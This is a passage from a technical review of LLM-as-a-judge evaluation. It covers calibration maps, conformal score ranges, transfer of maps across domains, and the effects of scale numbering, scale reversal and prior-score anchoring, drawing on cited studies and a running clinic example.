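Quantile matching ranked first overall in that study. It cut the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points, and raised exact agreement with people to 55%. Several other methods came close on these two measures. Quantile matching's clearest advantage was in reproducing the distribution of human ratings, which it is designed to do. Correction also made some cheap judges competitive. Averaged over the methods, it brought GPT-OSS-20b's error within 0.023 points of GPT-5's, closing 84% of the original gap. The gap grew for one very small model, Qwen3.5-2b, perhaps because up to 20% of its outputs were unusable.

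Results depended more on the dataset than on the method. No method did well on BiGGen Bench, which covers nine abilities and has separate criteria for each task. A single map averages over all of them, so if a judge is lenient on one type of task and strict on another, the correction fits neither. Where tasks or criteria differ this much, each should have its own map, which increases the number of labels needed.

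Morandi examined whether a more flexible map justifies collecting many more labels. The first method, a Bayesian linear corrector, fits a straight line but starts from the mild assumption that the judge is roughly right. It can also use information from other rubrics when a new one has only five labels. The second, a neural flow, uses a small neural network to move each raw score step by step to its corrected value, so it can learn any smooth curve. The test used 200 further items on a 1-to-5 scale. The last column measures the mismatch between the two distributions, where 0 is a perfect match.

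| Correction | Labelled items | Error in the overall mean | Average error per item | Correlation with reference | Distribution mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.71 | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.156 |
| Bayesian linear | 100 | 0.04 | 0.356 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Bayesian linear | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.359 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
| Neural flow | 100 | 0.08 | 0.340 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Neural flow | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.320 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

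The linear corrector doesn't improve with the extra 1,400 labels because it has only an offset, a slope and a noise level to learn, and 100 items are enough for that. The flow keeps improving because it can learn the curvature in the judge's scale that a straight line misses. Correcting that curvature also raises the correlation, which depends on how close the relationship is to a straight line as well as on the order of the scores.

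Morandi concludes that the linear corrector is the better choice at around 100 labels and the flow at 1,000 or more. The evidence for choosing the linear corrector at 100 labels is weak. It led on the overall mean and the distribution, but the flow already had the smaller error per item. When Morandi repeated the linear fit on 50 random versions of the data, its error in the mean typically varied by about 0.04 points between versions, as much as its lead over the flow. Its distribution mismatch averaged 0.060, about the same as the flow's 0.058. Morandi ran the flow only once, so both of the linear corrector's leads in the table may come from a lucky split.

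The experiment also used no real judge and no human ratings. It took GPT-4's scores as the reference and distorted them with a formula to imitate a strict judge. The distortion included a bend that no straight line could fit, which favoured the flow. A real judge's scale may bend less or in other ways. Even with this advantage, a flow fitted to 1,500 labels reduced the error by only 0.04 points compared with a straight line fitted to 100. Most teams would do better to start with the straight line and spend the remaining money on ratings for the next task.

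### Combining criteria and judges

A map can do more when the judge provides several numbers per item. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi et al., 2024) is an early example of learned calibration. A language model answers several rubric questions about a text, and a small neural network trained on human ratings uses the score distributions for all the answers to predict a person's overall rating. Because the network learns how much each criterion counts, it can change the ranking of the texts. In the clinic's case, it could learn from the manager's ratings that she cares more about appointments than the deadline. Part of the network is specific to each rater, so it can also learn that one colleague is stricter than another.

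The same approach works with several judges. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) examined whether a panel that chooses the better of two answers should keep only its most accurate judges. On RewardBench 2, a set of 1,865 difficult pairs, calibrating all 174 judges together gave a log loss of 0.006, against 0.013 for the best five. (Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.) Weak judges can help because a calibration map can learn how their votes relate to the correct answer. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, since the software can reverse its votes.

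Li used half of each dataset to fit the maps, which few teams could do for their own tasks. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) treats the number of labels as the main constraint on a panel. Another judge may add information, but it also uses up some of the labels, so it is worth adding only if there are enough to learn how it differs from the others.

### Ranges with a stated coverage rate

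A corrected score can still be far from the human rating. Conformal prediction replaces the single number with a range that contains the human rating a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. It makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed.

Suppose the clinic has 99 labelled plans that it did not use to fit the map. For each plan, the software calculates the gap between the corrected score and the human rating. It then sorts the gaps from smallest to largest. For a 90% range it takes the 90th gap, say 1.2 points. A new plan with a corrected score of 7.4 then gets a range from 6.2 to 8.6.

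This works because the new plan's gap, when ranked with the other 99, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th of those 99 gaps. In general, with n labelled items and an allowed miss rate of α, the software takes the gap in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. This reasoning applies only if the new plan comes from the same population as the labelled ones.

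Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, applied the idea to judges that score answers to questions about images. They used a variant that predicts the human rating from the judge's probabilities for the scores 1 to 5, so the width of the range can differ between items. On a benchmark with 14 types of task, the ranges for the judge LLaVA-Critic-7B contained the human rating 90% of the time, as intended, but were 3.05 points wide on average. The scale is only 4 points long, so a typical range might run from 1.9 to 4.95, which does little to help someone decide whether an answer is good enough.

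The title's claim that such judges can rank is generous, since the three judges' overall correlations with people were between 0.30 and 0.46. Ranking and scoring differ more clearly within single tasks. LLaVA-Critic had its highest correlation, 0.507, on questions about charts, but its ranges there were 3.08 points wide. On questions based on Wikipedia images, its correlation was only 0.164, but its ranges were narrower, at 2.38 points. Narrow ranges don't prove that a judge is good, because if people give nearly every answer a 4, even a judge whose scores are unrelated to quality can have narrow ranges around 4.

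The quality of the human ratings matters too. On a set of image captions, the same judge and method produced ranges only 0.68 points wide, and the correlation was 0.906. Captioning is a single, well-defined task, and each rating averaged several people's scores. The 14-task benchmark had one rater per answer, so its ranges also had to allow for that person's inconsistency. The task and the ratings both differed, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

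The 90% is an average over all items, so coverage can be lower for some kinds of item. After Kumar and colleagues rounded the ranges to whole scores, coverage rose to 98.1% overall but was only 88.9% for answers that people had rated 1. Judges tended to overrate these answers. A team that uses the ranges to catch bad plans should check coverage for bad plans separately.

### Whether the map still works somewhere else

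The main objection to calibration is that a correction fitted to one judge, one kind of task and one group of raters may make the scores worse if any of these changes.

A new judge needs its own correction. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, ran five judges on 6,853 items for which physicians had decided whether a response met a criterion. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. GPT-5 did so nearly 19 percentage points less often, while the largest open models did so too often. A correction fitted for GPT-5 would make those models' scores even more lenient. The labelled set can be reused, so switching judges only requires running the new one on the same items.

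Each new task needs new human ratings, which are the expensive part. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested how well maps carry over between eight domains, including school mathematics, summarisation and programming. Judges gave the probability that an answer was correct, and the study compared two ways of adjusting the log odds of that probability. Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a constant, while Platt scaling multiplies them by a constant and adds an offset. The table shows how often, in the 448 main tests, a map gave probabilities with a larger squared error than the raw ones.

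| Map | Fitted on 24 items from another domain | Fitted on 16 items from the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

The simpler map works much better in new domains. The offset in Platt scaling probably explains the difference, since it partly reflects how often answers were correct in the old domain. Labels from the new domain help both maps, and they reduced the average error more than maps borrowed from other domains did. A borrowed map can do more harm when the raw scores are already good. For four newer judges with more accurate raw probabilities, borrowed Platt maps made the results worse in 55% of the tests.

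The difference in answer accuracy between the old and new domains does not reliably predict how much the error changes. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee a good map without labels from the new domain or further assumptions. Suppose every new item looks alike and gets the same raw score. The true share of correct answers could be 25% or 75%, and the unlabelled data would be identical in both cases. Any number the map gives is then off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

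A map can improve the probabilities and still lead to worse decisions. In one test, software accepted answers with a probability of at least 0.5 and sent the rest for review. Platt maps fitted on the other domains pushed many scores below that cut-off, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37% and the expected cost rose from 0.507 to 0.728. Anyone who replaces a map should therefore reconsider the cut-off too. The audit checked correctness automatically and used no human ratings of quality, so the exact rates may not apply to a judge like the clinic's.

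Landesberg and Narayan propose checking an old correction map before reusing it. For each new system, time period or group of users, the team collects a few new ratings and tests whether the corrected scores are right on average. If they aren't, the team fits a new map or stops reporting absolute scores. In a test on 4,961 prompts, a map fitted on one chat system passed this check for three others but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose corrected scores were too high by 0.31 on average. GPT-5 provided the reference ratings, so the test showed that the check can detect a shift, but not how often it would detect one using human ratings.

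A judge's average error can also be small because its errors cancel. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, the raw scores of the judge Phi-4 were only 0.08 points too high on average, but they were 1.98 points too high for answers that people rated 1 and 1.04 points too low for answers they rated 5. Any noisy ratings would produce some of this pattern, but checking the error at several levels of the corrected score would still reveal more than the overall average does.

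Judges can also be on the same scale and still be wrong. Züfle and colleagues applied the maps they had derived from conversations between strangers to 200 phone calls in which people booked or changed flights with an AI system or a human agent. For the overall score, the average distance between the judges' distributions fell from 1.44 to 0.29, so the judges now used the scale in similar ways. But most of them were no better at picking the more successful or more human-sounding of two calls than a rule that always chose the shorter one. The rule matched the majority of human raters 65.0% of the time on success and 60.4% on human-likeness, while individual raters did so 84.2% and 86.7% of the time.

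Changing the raters can change what the corrected scores estimate. Bassett and colleagues had a second set of specialists score 30 of the diagnoses. On diagnostic accuracy, these specialists' scores had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the first panels' scores, compared with 0.68 for the language-model jury's scores. The comparison is small, and the second panels did not have the patients' records, but a correction fitted to their scores might have looked quite different. If the clinic's receptionists rate the labelled plans, the corrected scores estimate the ratings receptionists would give, and the doctors may disagree with them.

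## Does the score follow the rubric's words or its numerals?

In the simplest account of pointwise scoring, the judge matches each plan to a level description and writes down the number beside it. The choice of numbers then shouldn't matter. The clinic could number its levels from 1 to 5, from 0 to 10 or from −2 to 2, and every plan would keep the same normalised score:

normalised = (raw − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

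Plan B's 4 on the scale from 1 to 5 normalises to 0.75. A judge that rated plan B equally highly on the other two scales would give it 7.5 and 1. Researchers test the simple account by changing the scale's numbers, keeping the items and criteria the same, and checking whether the normalised scores change.

### How numbers change people's ratings

People also respond to the numbers on a scale. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, describe a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, who kept the words at both ends of a scale but numbered it from −5 to +5 instead of 0 to 10. People chose the lower half less often when its numbers were negative, because they took the bottom of the scale to mean the opposite of the quality being rated rather than its absence. In a 2007 study by Tourangeau and colleagues, numbering a seven-point scale from −3 to +3 instead of 1 to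 7 moved answers towards the positive end.

On the clinic's scale, a 0 out of 10 suggests that a plan does nothing for the goal, while a −5 suggests that it makes matters worse. A judge that scores differently because of the minus sign may therefore be interpreting the scale as many people would. This is harder to defend when the prompt defines the lowest score and the judge uses it as if it meant something else.

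### Changing the range, the sign and the format

Jo and colleagues asked five recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, to score 1,700 sentences from US news for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity. They used 16 scales, covering every combination of four lengths (3, 5, 11 and 21 points), two signs (centred on zero, or without negative numbers) and two formats (whole numbers only, or any number in the range). They compared pairs of scales that differed in only one of these respects.

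The table shows how far the normalised scores moved on average, and how many texts moved to a different third of the scale, for example from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic".

| What changed | Average movement | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Range | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Some of this movement is harmless. A three-point scale of whole numbers allows only 0, 0.5 and 1 after normalisation, so rounding alone can move a score by up to 0.25. Switching formats on such a scale moved scores by 0.146 on average, and rounding could explain most of that. On a 21-point scale, rounding can move a score by at most 0.025, but scores still moved by 0.078 on average.

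The words also changed with the length of the scale. On the whole-number scales for political leaning, the top level was "right" with three points and "far right" with five. A judge that followed the words perfectly would therefore give a moderately right-wing sentence 1.0 on the first scale and 0.75 on the second. Comparisons between signed and unsigned scales aren't affected, because the labels depended only on the number of points.

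The prompt told the models to give a comment the lowest score if it showed no toxicity. Yet on scales centred on zero that allowed decimals, 47% to 52% of the comments scored in the top third, compared with 12% to 22% on the same kind of scale without negative numbers. Jo and colleagues suggest that the models treated 0 as "not toxic", whatever the lowest number was. For example, a score of 2 for a slightly toxic comment normalises to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 10 but 0.7 on a scale from −5 to +5.

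Depending on what changed, 29% to 40% of the comments switched category, compared with 13% to 15% of the news sentences and 8% to 10% of the film reviews. Toxicity was the only quality in the study that runs from absent to strong. The other two run between opposites. Jo and colleagues recommend scales without negative numbers for qualities that start at absent, but they tested only one, so they can't rule out that other differences between the tasks caused the gap. The advice also applies to the clinic's judge, which rates how fully a plan meets a goal, starting from "not at all".

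A detailed rubric didn't help. It split each quality into four or five dimensions, described low, middle and high evidence for each, and had the model score every dimension before giving a final score. For each kind of change, sensitivity stayed within 0.007 of what it was without the rubric. This suggests that the models' difficulty was in turning a judgment into a number. A more detailed description of what makes a comment toxic doesn't solve that problem, because it doesn't specify how toxic a comment should be to score a 2.

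More internal reasoning helped only a little. When three open models went from their lowest to their highest reasoning setting, the average movement fell by 0.016 for a change of sign and by less for the other changes. But for Qwen3.8 27B, one of the three, the share of texts that switched category after a change of range rose from 19.1% to 22.0%.

The choice of scale also affected agreement with human labels, but unevenly. For sentiment, rank correlations with human ratings stayed between 0.87 and 0.95 on every scale and were lowest on three-point scales of whole numbers. For political leaning, a model's macro F1 differed by 0.09 to 0.23 between its best and worst scales. The political labels described the news outlet, not the sentence, so they are weak evidence of which scale is best.

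### Why scores collapsed on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) changed only the minimum and maximum in a prompt that asked for a number between them. GPT-5-mini used 13 scales to score its own 2,284 answers to questions from six benchmarks. Of its scores on the other scales, 14.2% differed from its 0-to-5 scores by more than 10 points out of 100, and 5.7% by more than 20. Rounding to the nearest whole number on the 0-to-5 scale can't explain these differences, because it moves a score by at most 10 points.

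Familiar scales did better than unusual ones. About 10% of the scores moved by more than 10 points on scales from 0 to 10, 0 to 50 and 0 to 100, compared with 24.0% on a scale from 0.74 to 1.48.

Another test compared more unusual ranges with the 0–100 scale. The table shows five of them, with GPT-5-mini's most common raw score for each. The last column is an average over the six benchmarks.

| Scale | Most common raw score | Share of answers with that score | The same score, normalised | Scores that moved more than 10 points |
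|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 4.0 | 77.0% | 1.00 | 15.9% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 0.90 | 59.2% |
| 6 to 7 | 7.0 | 77.9% | 1.00 | 16.0% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 0.80 | 81.5% |
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 2.04 | 53.1% | 1.00 | 12.1% |

The scales from 6 to 7 and from 6.2 to 7.2 are both one point wide, so width can't explain the difference between 16.0% and 81.5%. The judge usually wrote 7.0 on both scales, which is full marks on the first but 0.2 below the top on the second, where it normalises to 0.80. On the second scale, the judge probably assessed the answers just as favourably but wrote a round number near the top instead of the top itself.

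An uneven maximum does no harm if the nearest round number is close enough. On the scale from 1.3 to 2.04, the judge also wrote 2.0 fairly often, but that normalises to 0.95. The figure for moves of more than 10 points on the scale from 3.7 to 4.7 needs more caution, because a 4.6 there is exactly 10 points below full marks and tiny rounding differences can decide whether it counts. The share that moved by more than 20 points was 22.7%, compared with 57.7% on the scale from 6.2 to 7.2.

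Kim and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. One listed every permitted score, from 6.2 to 7.2 in steps of 0.1. The other told the judge to give 7.2 to a fully correct answer, 6.2 to a completely incorrect one, and a score in between to a partly correct one. The table shows the share of scores that still differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-5 scale.

| Benchmark | Original prompt | List of permitted scores | Ends of the scale described |
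|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| AIME (harder competition maths) | 63.3% | 25.8% | 14.2% |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 83.5% | 67.0% | 22.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

One sentence explaining what the ends of the scale mean worked much better than the list of numbers. The original prompt didn't describe any levels, so the collapse shows what can happen when the judge is given only numbers. The improvement with the sentence is evidence that words can override the effect of the numbers.

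The description helped least with open-ended requests. "Fully correct" has a clear meaning for a maths answer but not for advice, and a judge may reasonably withhold the top score from an answer that is good but not perfect. The same difference between task types appeared across the 13 scales when the study added two more benchmarks. On tasks that require judging quality, 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers.

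Judges differed widely in how they handled the scale from 0.74 to 1.48. On the expert-level science and harder maths questions, 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores and 12.7% of GPT-5.4's moved by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-5 scale. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 99.1% with the 8B model and 94.0% with the 70B model, so using a larger model alone didn't solve the problem.

Scores also changed when the instructions were translated, which replaces every word but is meant to keep the meaning. With the scale from 0.74 to 1.48, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum to 33.9% of English answers when the instructions were in English, 21.9% when they were in Korean, 14.3% in Chinese and 38.7% in Japanese. On open-ended requests, the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points rose from 28.8% with English instructions to 53.8% with Korean ones. A team that has tested a scale in one language should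 test it again after translating the prompt.

When Kim and colleagues scored eight models' answers on six of the scales, the scores shifted but the models ranked in the same order on all six. On open-ended requests, the models' average scores were 9.4 and 9.8 points lower on the two most troublesome scales than on the scale from 0 to 5. The choice of scale wouldn't have changed which model came out best, but it could have made a system fail a required average of 90.

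### Reversing the scale

A more direct test pits the words against the numbers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, gave judges the same rubric in two directions. If 5 means "excellent" in one version, 1 means "excellent" in the other. The software then converts the reversed scores back:

converted = (lowest + highest) − raw

For the clinic, 1 on the reversed scale would mean "meets both with time to spare" and 5 would mean "misses both". A judge that follows the words and gives plan B a 4 on the normal scale should give it a 2 on the reversed one, which converts back to 4. A judge that follows the numbers would give it a 4 again, which converts to 2.

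The study tested seven judges on five benchmarks at a temperature of zero. Raw agreement between the two directions is misleading, because a judge may also disagree with itself when it sees the same prompt twice. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the normal version a second time and subtracted:

reversal effect = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between the normal and reversed runs

The table shows exact agreement for six of the judges on SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries scored from 1 to 5.

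| Judge | Two normal runs | Normal and reversed | Reversal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 points |

Reversing the scale affected Gemma more than GPT-5.4, although the two look equally robust in the middle column. Gemma gave almost the same scores whenever it saw the same prompt, so nearly all its disagreement came from the reversal. GPT-5.4 disagreed with itself on 14% of the summaries even when the prompt was the same, and reversing the scale added only about 4 points to that. On MT-Bench, where the scale ran from 1 to 10, Gemma had the highest raw agreement of the seven judges and also the largest reversal effect, at 33.3 points.

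The effect was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and in 30 it exceeded 2 points, which Kim and colleagues use as a practical threshold. In 25 of those 30, the 95% interval lay entirely above zero. Scores were slightly less repeatable with the reversed prompt than with the normal one, but this explains little of the effect. In a check with GPT-4o-mini, using the average repeatability of the two directions reduced the effect from 25.2 to 23.4 points.

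Even Gemma, the judge with the largest effect, followed the reversed descriptions most of the time. Its two scores agreed after conversion on 62.3% of the MT-Bench answers. A judge that ignored the descriptions and wrote the same number in both directions would agree with itself only when it wrote a 3 on a five-point scale, and never on a scale from 1 to 10, which has no middle number.

Describing every score level didn't remove the reversal effect either. The SummEval prompt described only the two ends of the scale, as "very poor" and "excellent", while BiGGen Bench has a written description for each of its five scores. GPT-4o-mini's reversal effect was 24.9 points on SummEval and 24.2 on BiGGen Bench. Gemma's was smaller on BiGGen Bench (12.3, compared with 16.9 on SummEval), and Qwen3.5-27B's was larger (5.3, compared with 2.7). The two benchmarks also contain different tasks, so the comparison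 can't show how much difference the extra descriptions made.

The effect was usually smaller when the judge had something to check its answer against. On SummEval, the effect for six of the seven judges was smallest on factual consistency, which they could check against the article, and largest on coherence or relevance. For the seventh, GPT-5.4, it was largest on consistency. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that a judge without a reference has to make up its own standard while scoring. On BiGGen Bench, however, safety was the second most affected ability even though it had explicit criteria.

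The other two studies compared different scales without subtracting the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. The 14.2% figure for the 13 scales came from GPT-5-mini. In the reversal study, that model changed its score on 17% to 36% of items when given an identical prompt again, and a change of one level on a scale from 1 to 5 is 25 points out of 100. The prompts differed, so the figures don't transfer exactly, but this variation could account for much of the 14.2%. It could also account for many of the category changes that Jo and colleagues found in one text in five, since they ran three of their models at a temperature of 1. It can't explain why 81.5% of scores moved on one scale and 16.0% on another of the same width, or why the share of comments in the top third more than doubled.

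### What averaging both directions achieves

Scoring each item on both the normal and reversed scales and averaging the results seems an obvious remedy. Suppose a plan deserves a score of q on a five-point scale and the judge tends to write numbers that are too high by b. It writes q + b on the normal scale and 6 − q + b on the reversed scale, which converts back to q − b. The average is q, so the error cancels out.

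This works only if the error is the same in both directions. If it is b₁ on the normal scale and b₂ on the reversed one, the average is

q + (b₁ − b₂) / 2

and half the difference remains. A judge that writes too high a number on the familiar scale but handles the reversed one correctly would still be too generous after averaging.

Averaging both directions brought the scores closer to human ratings than a single normal run did in 13 of 14 cases, although the gains were mostly below 0.02 on Kendall's tau. On the three benchmarks with a known better answer in each pair, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases, for example from 82.8% to 85.9% for Gemma on RewardBench.

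But averaging any two runs reduces noise and breaks ties, which gives it an advantage over a single run. Kim and colleagues therefore compared the average of one normal and one reversed run with averages of two normal runs and of two reversed runs, using four open models on five benchmarks. The mixed average did not clearly beat both alternatives in any of the 20 cases. For Gemma on RewardBench, it beat two normal runs by 2.8 percentage points but two reversed runs by only 0.2. On SummEval, Gemma's mixed average agreed slightly less well with people than its average of two normal runs did.

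The remaining benefit of scoring in both directions is that nobody has to choose one, a choice that can affect how systems are ranked. On BiGGen Bench, five of the seven judges ranked the systems identically in both directions. The other two put a different system first when the direction changed, and GPT-4o-mini's two rankings had a Kendall's tau of only 0.286. Ordinary variation between runs explains part of such differences. The clinic has little reason to pay for a second, reversed run of every plan. It could compare the two directions once on a sample, then use a judge that passes and score in the normal direction.

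### Why familiar scales can still agree

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* reports less worrying results. Six language models scored 5,497 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with decimals allowed. The intraclass correlation between a model's normalised scores on the three scales averaged about 0.94 for sentence similarity, 0.95 for toxicity and 0.96 for moral choices. It was lower for summaries, at about 0.79, and for chatbot answers, at 0.74. For the smallest model, Mistral 7B, it was only 0.48 on chatbot answers.

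All three scales start at zero and run up to a round number, and nothing in them leads the judge to treat zero as a midpoint or to stop at a round number below the top. This explains how toxicity scores could be so stable here and so unstable for Jo and colleagues, whose largest effect came from adding negative numbers. It also fits the results of *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, where the scales from 0 to 10 and 0 to 100 caused far less trouble than those with odd limits.

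The measures differ as well. The same change in scores lowers an intraclass correlation less when the items vary more in quality. Suppose a change of scale moves normalised scores by 0.10 on average, the figure from Jo and colleagues, and the movements are random and follow a bell curve. The intraclass correlation is then 0.92 if the items' quality has a standard deviation of 0.3, but 0.74 if the standard deviation is 0.15. A mix of toxic and harmless comments varies more than a set of competent summaries of one article. A high correlation across a mixed set of items therefore doesn't guarantee that three similar plans would keep their normalised scores on another scale.

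The study's evidence for preferring the 0–5 scale is weaker. Twelve graduate students rated 150 of the items on all three scales. The intraclass correlation between their average ratings and the models' averages was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale for chatbot answers and on the 0–100 scale for sentence similarity, but each benchmark contributed only 25 items.

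The weak result for 0 to 10 may also be due to the human raters. The models agreed with each other slightly better on this scale than on the other two. The six women were as consistent on it as on the 0 to 5 scale (0.932 and 0.933), but the reliability of the six men's average fell from 0.904 to 0.836, and their agreement with the models fell from 0.839 to 0.751. A drop that depends so much on six raters is a poor reason to avoid a scale. A team can reasonably choose any of the three as long as it sticks to one, because scores from different scales aren't fully interchangeable even in these results.

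### Preferences for particular numbers

The 7.0 on the scale from 6.2 to 7.2 suggests that a judge can favour certain numbers whatever they stand for. Jo and colleagues also found that scores clustered on whole numbers and on the midpoint of the scale. A probability-weighted score would still reflect this preference.

In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn estimate a model's bias toward particular numbers by having it produce random numbers, in some cases with the judging task in the prompt. They then use the estimate to adjust the model's score probabilities.

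A simple adjustment of this kind would divide each score's probability by how often the model writes that number in general, then rescale the results to sum to 1. Suppose the clinic's judge gives a plan a 7 and an 8 with probability 0.5 each, but writes 7 twice as often as 8 when asked for a random number. The adjustment makes the 8 twice as likely as the 7 and raises the average from 7.5 to 7.67. It assumes that the judge has the same bias toward certain numbers when scoring as when picking at random. If the bias is measured with the task in the prompt, it may partly reflect the judge's view that many plans deserve a 7, and dividing by it would remove that information.

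*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2026) examines two other changes that should not affect the score: reordering the rubric's levels and changing the labels that identify the scores. Listing "5 = excellent" first instead of last keeps every number paired with the same words. If the scores change anyway, the cause is the position of the words in the prompt, and renumbering the scale won't help. Replacing the numbers with letters is another way to separate the effect of order from the effect of the numbers, since a letter has a place in a sequence but no obvious size.

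### What would settle the question

None of these experiments completely separates the effect of the words from that of the numbers. The comparison of 13 scales had no level descriptions, Jo and colleagues changed some of the words along with the length of the scale, and the reversal study used a direction that judges rarely see. The same reversal effect could also arise in two ways. A judge might decide on "excellent" and then write 5 because 5 is usually the top score, which is an error only in the last step. It would be a more serious problem if a low number lowered the judge's assessment itself.

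An experiment could settle this by varying the words and the numbers independently on the same items. Each judge would use three rubrics, one with no descriptions, one with only the ends described and one with every level described. Each rubric would appear with four kinds of label: ordinary numbers, reversed numbers, an uneven range and letters. If scores follow the words, fuller descriptions should shrink the differences between labels until they are no larger than the differences between identical runs. If the numbers themselves affect scores, the differences should persist even when every level is described.

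Three additions would make the result easier to interpret. The first is the judge's written explanations, which would show whether it changed its opinion or only wrote the wrong number; praise followed by the worst score would suggest a wrong number. The second is scores from people using the same scales, because a shift that human raters share is part of how readers understand the scale. The third is human ratings with the paraphrased rubrics, to confirm that the new wording means the same as the old. "Some disruption" and "limited disruption" may look equivalent to the person who rewrites a rubric but still lead the clinic's staff to give different scores.

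The evidence so far suggests that most judges follow the rubric's words on most items, but the numerals also affect the score, much more in some models than in others. Their effect is strongest when a scale uses negative numbers for a quality that can only be absent or present, when its limits are uneven, or when the prompt doesn't say what the ends mean. The clinic can avoid all three problems with a 1-to-5 scale where higher is better and both ends are described.

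It can also test its own judge without human ratings, using two normal runs and one reversed run on about 100 old plans, or about 300 calls. The reversal effect would then have a standard error of roughly 4 or 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect an effect like Gemma's 17 points on summaries, but not to distinguish GPT-5.4's 4 points from zero.

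## Do reference examples and earlier scores steady the judge or bias it?

The clinic's rubric can define a 3 as a plan that "meets one of the two" parts of the goal, but it can't show what such a plan looks like. If the prompt also includes a reference example, such as an old plan that the manager gave a 3, the judge can compare plan B with it. However, the number itself might pull plan B's score towards 3, whatever the old plan was like.

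Psychologists use the term anchoring for people's tendency to move their estimates towards a number they have just seen, even if it carries no information. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) recounts a demonstration by Tversky and Kahneman (1974). People who had just seen a wheel of fortune stop at 10 put the share of African countries in the UN at 25%, while those who had seen it stop at 65 said 45%.

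A simple formula makes the worry concrete. Let q be the score the judge would give without any number in the prompt, and let a be the number in the prompt. If the judge moves a fraction w of the way from q to a, the new score is

score = (1 − w)q + wa

Suppose, using invented figures, that plan B would score 4.0 without an example and that w is 0.25. Plan B then gets 3.25 after a weak plan that scored 1, and 4.25 after a strong plan that scored 5. If the assistant goes ahead with any plan that scores at least 4, the choice of example determines whether it carries out plan B.

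An example could also push the score away from its own. Plan B may look better than it is next to a terrible plan and worse than it is next to an excellent one. But a change in the score can also be a correction. If the manager would give plan B a 3.5, a strong example that lowers the judge's score from 4.0 to 3.5 has helped by showing what a 5 requires. Telling a helpful shift from a harmful one therefore requires human ratings.

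### Earlier scores for the same item

Automated workflows often leave old scores in the judge's prompt. For example, when the clinic's assistant revises a rejected plan, the prompt may contain both the new draft and the old draft's score.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this by having judges score the same answer under three prompts, on a scale from 0 to 5 with 4 as the pass mark. The first prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric. The second added that the answer was a revision. The third also included an attempt number and a "prior score", which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99. The answer's score should have been the same under all three prompts.

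The study used 20 answers, five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight models scored every answer 100 times with each prompt at each of four temperatures. The table compares the prompt that includes the prior score with the plain prompt.

| Judge | Change in average score | The same change in standard deviations | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
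|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

For every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, the 95% interval for the change in average score was below zero. The largest shift in standard deviations, 0.71, was for a small Llama model whose scores vary little, and it changed few decisions. Claude's shift was smaller in standard deviations but reduced its passes by more than a fifth. Temperature made no clear difference.

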